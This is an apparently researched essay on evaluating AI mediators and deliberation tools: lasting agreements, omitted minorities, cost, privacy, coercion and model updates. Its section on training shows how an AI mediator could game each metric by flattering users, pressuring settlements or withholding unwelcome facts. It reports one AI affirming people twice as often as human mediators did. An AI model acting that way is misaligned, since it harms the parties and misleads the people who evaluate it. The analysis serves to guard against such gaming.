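Deliberation can affect people's actions and opinions differently. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 American voters who had spent a weekend in 2019 discussing policy, and a control group of 844. Ten months later, the deliberators' policy views had largely returned to where they started. But a year after the event, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about four points in the control group. Researchers who repeated only the policy questions would not have found this difference.

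The researchers checked that the differences between the two groups in age, party and other characteristics stayed stable as people dropped out, so attrition probably didn't cause the gap. An initial difference that the surveys missed could still have contributed. The result also comes from a whole weekend of discussion, which is much longer than an hour with the Habermas Machine.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that later reversion of opinions matters little for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, and memories fade. That is a good defence of using a group statement as advice. It is less convincing if a council presents the statement as common ground, because a childcare policy needs support for years after the session.

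#### Who the statement leaves out

People can keep endorsing a statement that ignores a minority, so an evaluator should also check the text itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes sorting contributions into viewpoints and scoring each viewpoint by how closely any clause in the statement matches it. In its hypothetical example, 12 of 200 people want better disabled access to transport. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and scores 0.52 for that viewpoint. The software would flag any score below 0.7, and one of the 12 could then challenge the clause. The paper does not report a trial of this design, so the 0.7 threshold is only a starting point.

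### Objections to a long follow-up

#### Cost

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* estimates that an experiment with 750 people in one-hour sessions would cost $11,000 to $15,000, mostly in payments to participants. At the same hourly rates, paying all of them for a ten-minute follow-up would add less than $2,000. Most of the money goes on the session, so it seems wasteful to skip the follow-up.

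Real disputes cost more to follow. The earlier experiment on asking and proposing would need 1,300 disputes, so paying each of the two parties $10 would cost $26,000, plus staff time. A provider can reduce this cost by following a random sample and using court files for the rest.

Resolution Systems Institute cites a study that put the net long-term benefit of one year's work by Hawaii's community mediation centres at $9.9 million, including lower spending on police, courts, housing and medical care. Savings like these depend heavily on disputes staying settled, so funders who want proof of savings need to know whether they do.

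#### Delay

A court may have to decide on a contract long before the first agreements are a year old, but it can decide in stages. First payments are often due within weeks, and coded transcripts are available at once. If these look good, the court could let the AI mediator handle a tenth of suitable cases, and expand only when the three-month and one-year results arrive. This limits the harm if the early signs are wrong.

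#### Confidentiality

Mediation is confidential, but an evaluator can find out whether the £300 was paid without knowing what people said. The provider can ask the parties about compliance and publish only totals. Coding transcripts is more intrusive, so people should be able to refuse it and still use the mediator. Even people who consent may be less frank if they know someone will read the conversation.

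The follow-up message can be a risk. A person who mediated with a violent former partner could be in danger if that partner sees a text asking "Are there any new problems?" Each party should choose at the start how the provider may contact them, and be able to opt out.

Welsh argues that private providers should have to report results if they want courts to enforce the agreements they produce. This seems a reasonable exchange for AI mediators too, since a settlement is worth much more to the person owed money if a court will enforce it.

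#### Models that change before the results arrive

A provider that updates its model every few months will never have one-year results for the current version. It can still track the agreements reached each month and, after an update, keep using the old version for a random tenth of disputes. If the two versions do equally well at three months, the old version's one-year results are more likely to apply to the new one.

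The provider can also learn things that remain true when the model changes. For example, whether private chats lead to more enforcement actions than shared ones is a question about the design of the process, so the answer may well hold through several updates. But if follow-ups repeatedly give different answers for different models, the provider should stop relying on old results.

#### Agreements that last because someone is afraid

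This is the most serious objection, because it applies even to a perfect follow-up. A tenant who fears the landlord may keep to terrible terms for years and never go to court. Barendrecht points out that a party who depends less on the other can impose a settlement. The law can also keep bad agreements in force. Welsh notes that American courts treat mediated agreements as "super-contracts" that they presume to be enforceable.

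An evaluator can look for fear and unfair terms separately. Specific questions seem to detect fear better than general ones. In a randomised trial of screening before family mediation, people were more likely to report physical violence when asked about particular behaviours than when asked broad questions. An AI mediator's users should therefore get a private question such as "Did anyone tell you what would happen if you refused?" as well as the general question about feeling free to say no.

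A lawyer who doesn't know which mediator handled each case could check the terms by comparing a sample of agreements with what courts award in similar disputes. The evaluator should report the results separately for landlords and tenants, or companies and customers, because an AI mediator may favour the companies that pay for it. Resolution Systems Institute describes a housing study that made a similar comparison. Landlords were more likely to win possession of the home in cases without mediation, so mediation doesn't appear to have made those tenants more likely to lose their homes.

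An agreement that someone keeps out of fear should not count as lasting. If the evaluator found that someone was keeping ten of B's 46 agreements because of threats, B would have 36, and A would be ahead if the same check removed fewer than six of its 42.

Unfairness is harder to score, because a party who wants to be paid today may sensibly accept less than a court would award. A low settlement is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it shouldn't disqualify an agreement by itself.

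### Training on a single measure

Developers will want to use these measures to improve their systems as well as to judge them. Training adjusts a model towards whatever raises its score, and every measure here has a way to raise it that doesn't help the parties:

| If a developer trained only on | The mediator could learn to |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | Flatter people and write vague proposals |
| Settlement rate | Press people to accept |
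| Procedural justice | Listen sympathetically and hold back unwelcome facts |
| Eliciting, from coded transcripts | Keep asking for solutions when the parties have none left |
| Compliance | Propose small sums payable at once |
| New problems | Persuade people to avoid each other |
| Return to court | Write terms that make it hard to sue |
| Relationship | Talk someone with a good claim into dropping it |
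| Lasting agreements per 100 disputes | Settle at the expense of whoever is least able to refuse |

These are predictions, but one result is consistent with the first. The AI that Bergen and Kraus tested affirmed people about twice as often as human mediators did. Right afterwards, people gave about as good ratings with the AI as with the human mediators, even though the AI's users seemed to become more entrenched. A developer training on those ratings would have had no reason to reduce the flattery.

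Training directly on durability would avoid some of these problems but would take a year per attempt. A developer would probably train a second model to predict from the transcript whether an agreement will last, and then reward the mediator for high predictions. The Habermas Machine's reward model similarly predicts people's rankings. But the mediator would then learn to produce conversations that get high predictions, whether or not the agreements last. If agreements with exact payment dates tend to last, it might add dates to every agreement, including dates the debtor can't meet.

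Combining several measures makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes choosing group statements by a weighted sum of endorsement and how well the text represents different viewpoints, with weights that participants help set. The paper also warns that people could game the representation scores to simulate inclusion. For example, a statement could mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles without committing anyone to buy them.

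The problem may get worse as mediators take on larger tasks. Tessler and colleagues point out that people already struggle to check a statement that draws on 1,000 opinions. As checking gets harder, the risk of rewarding behaviour that only looks right increases.

The best protection is to keep some measures away from the developer. An independent evaluator could interview a random sample of parties after a year, search the court files, and publish the results without giving the developer case-by-case data to train on. If endorsement rises over several versions of a mediator while the number of lasting agreements stays the same, the developer has probably been improving the ratings rather than the mediation.
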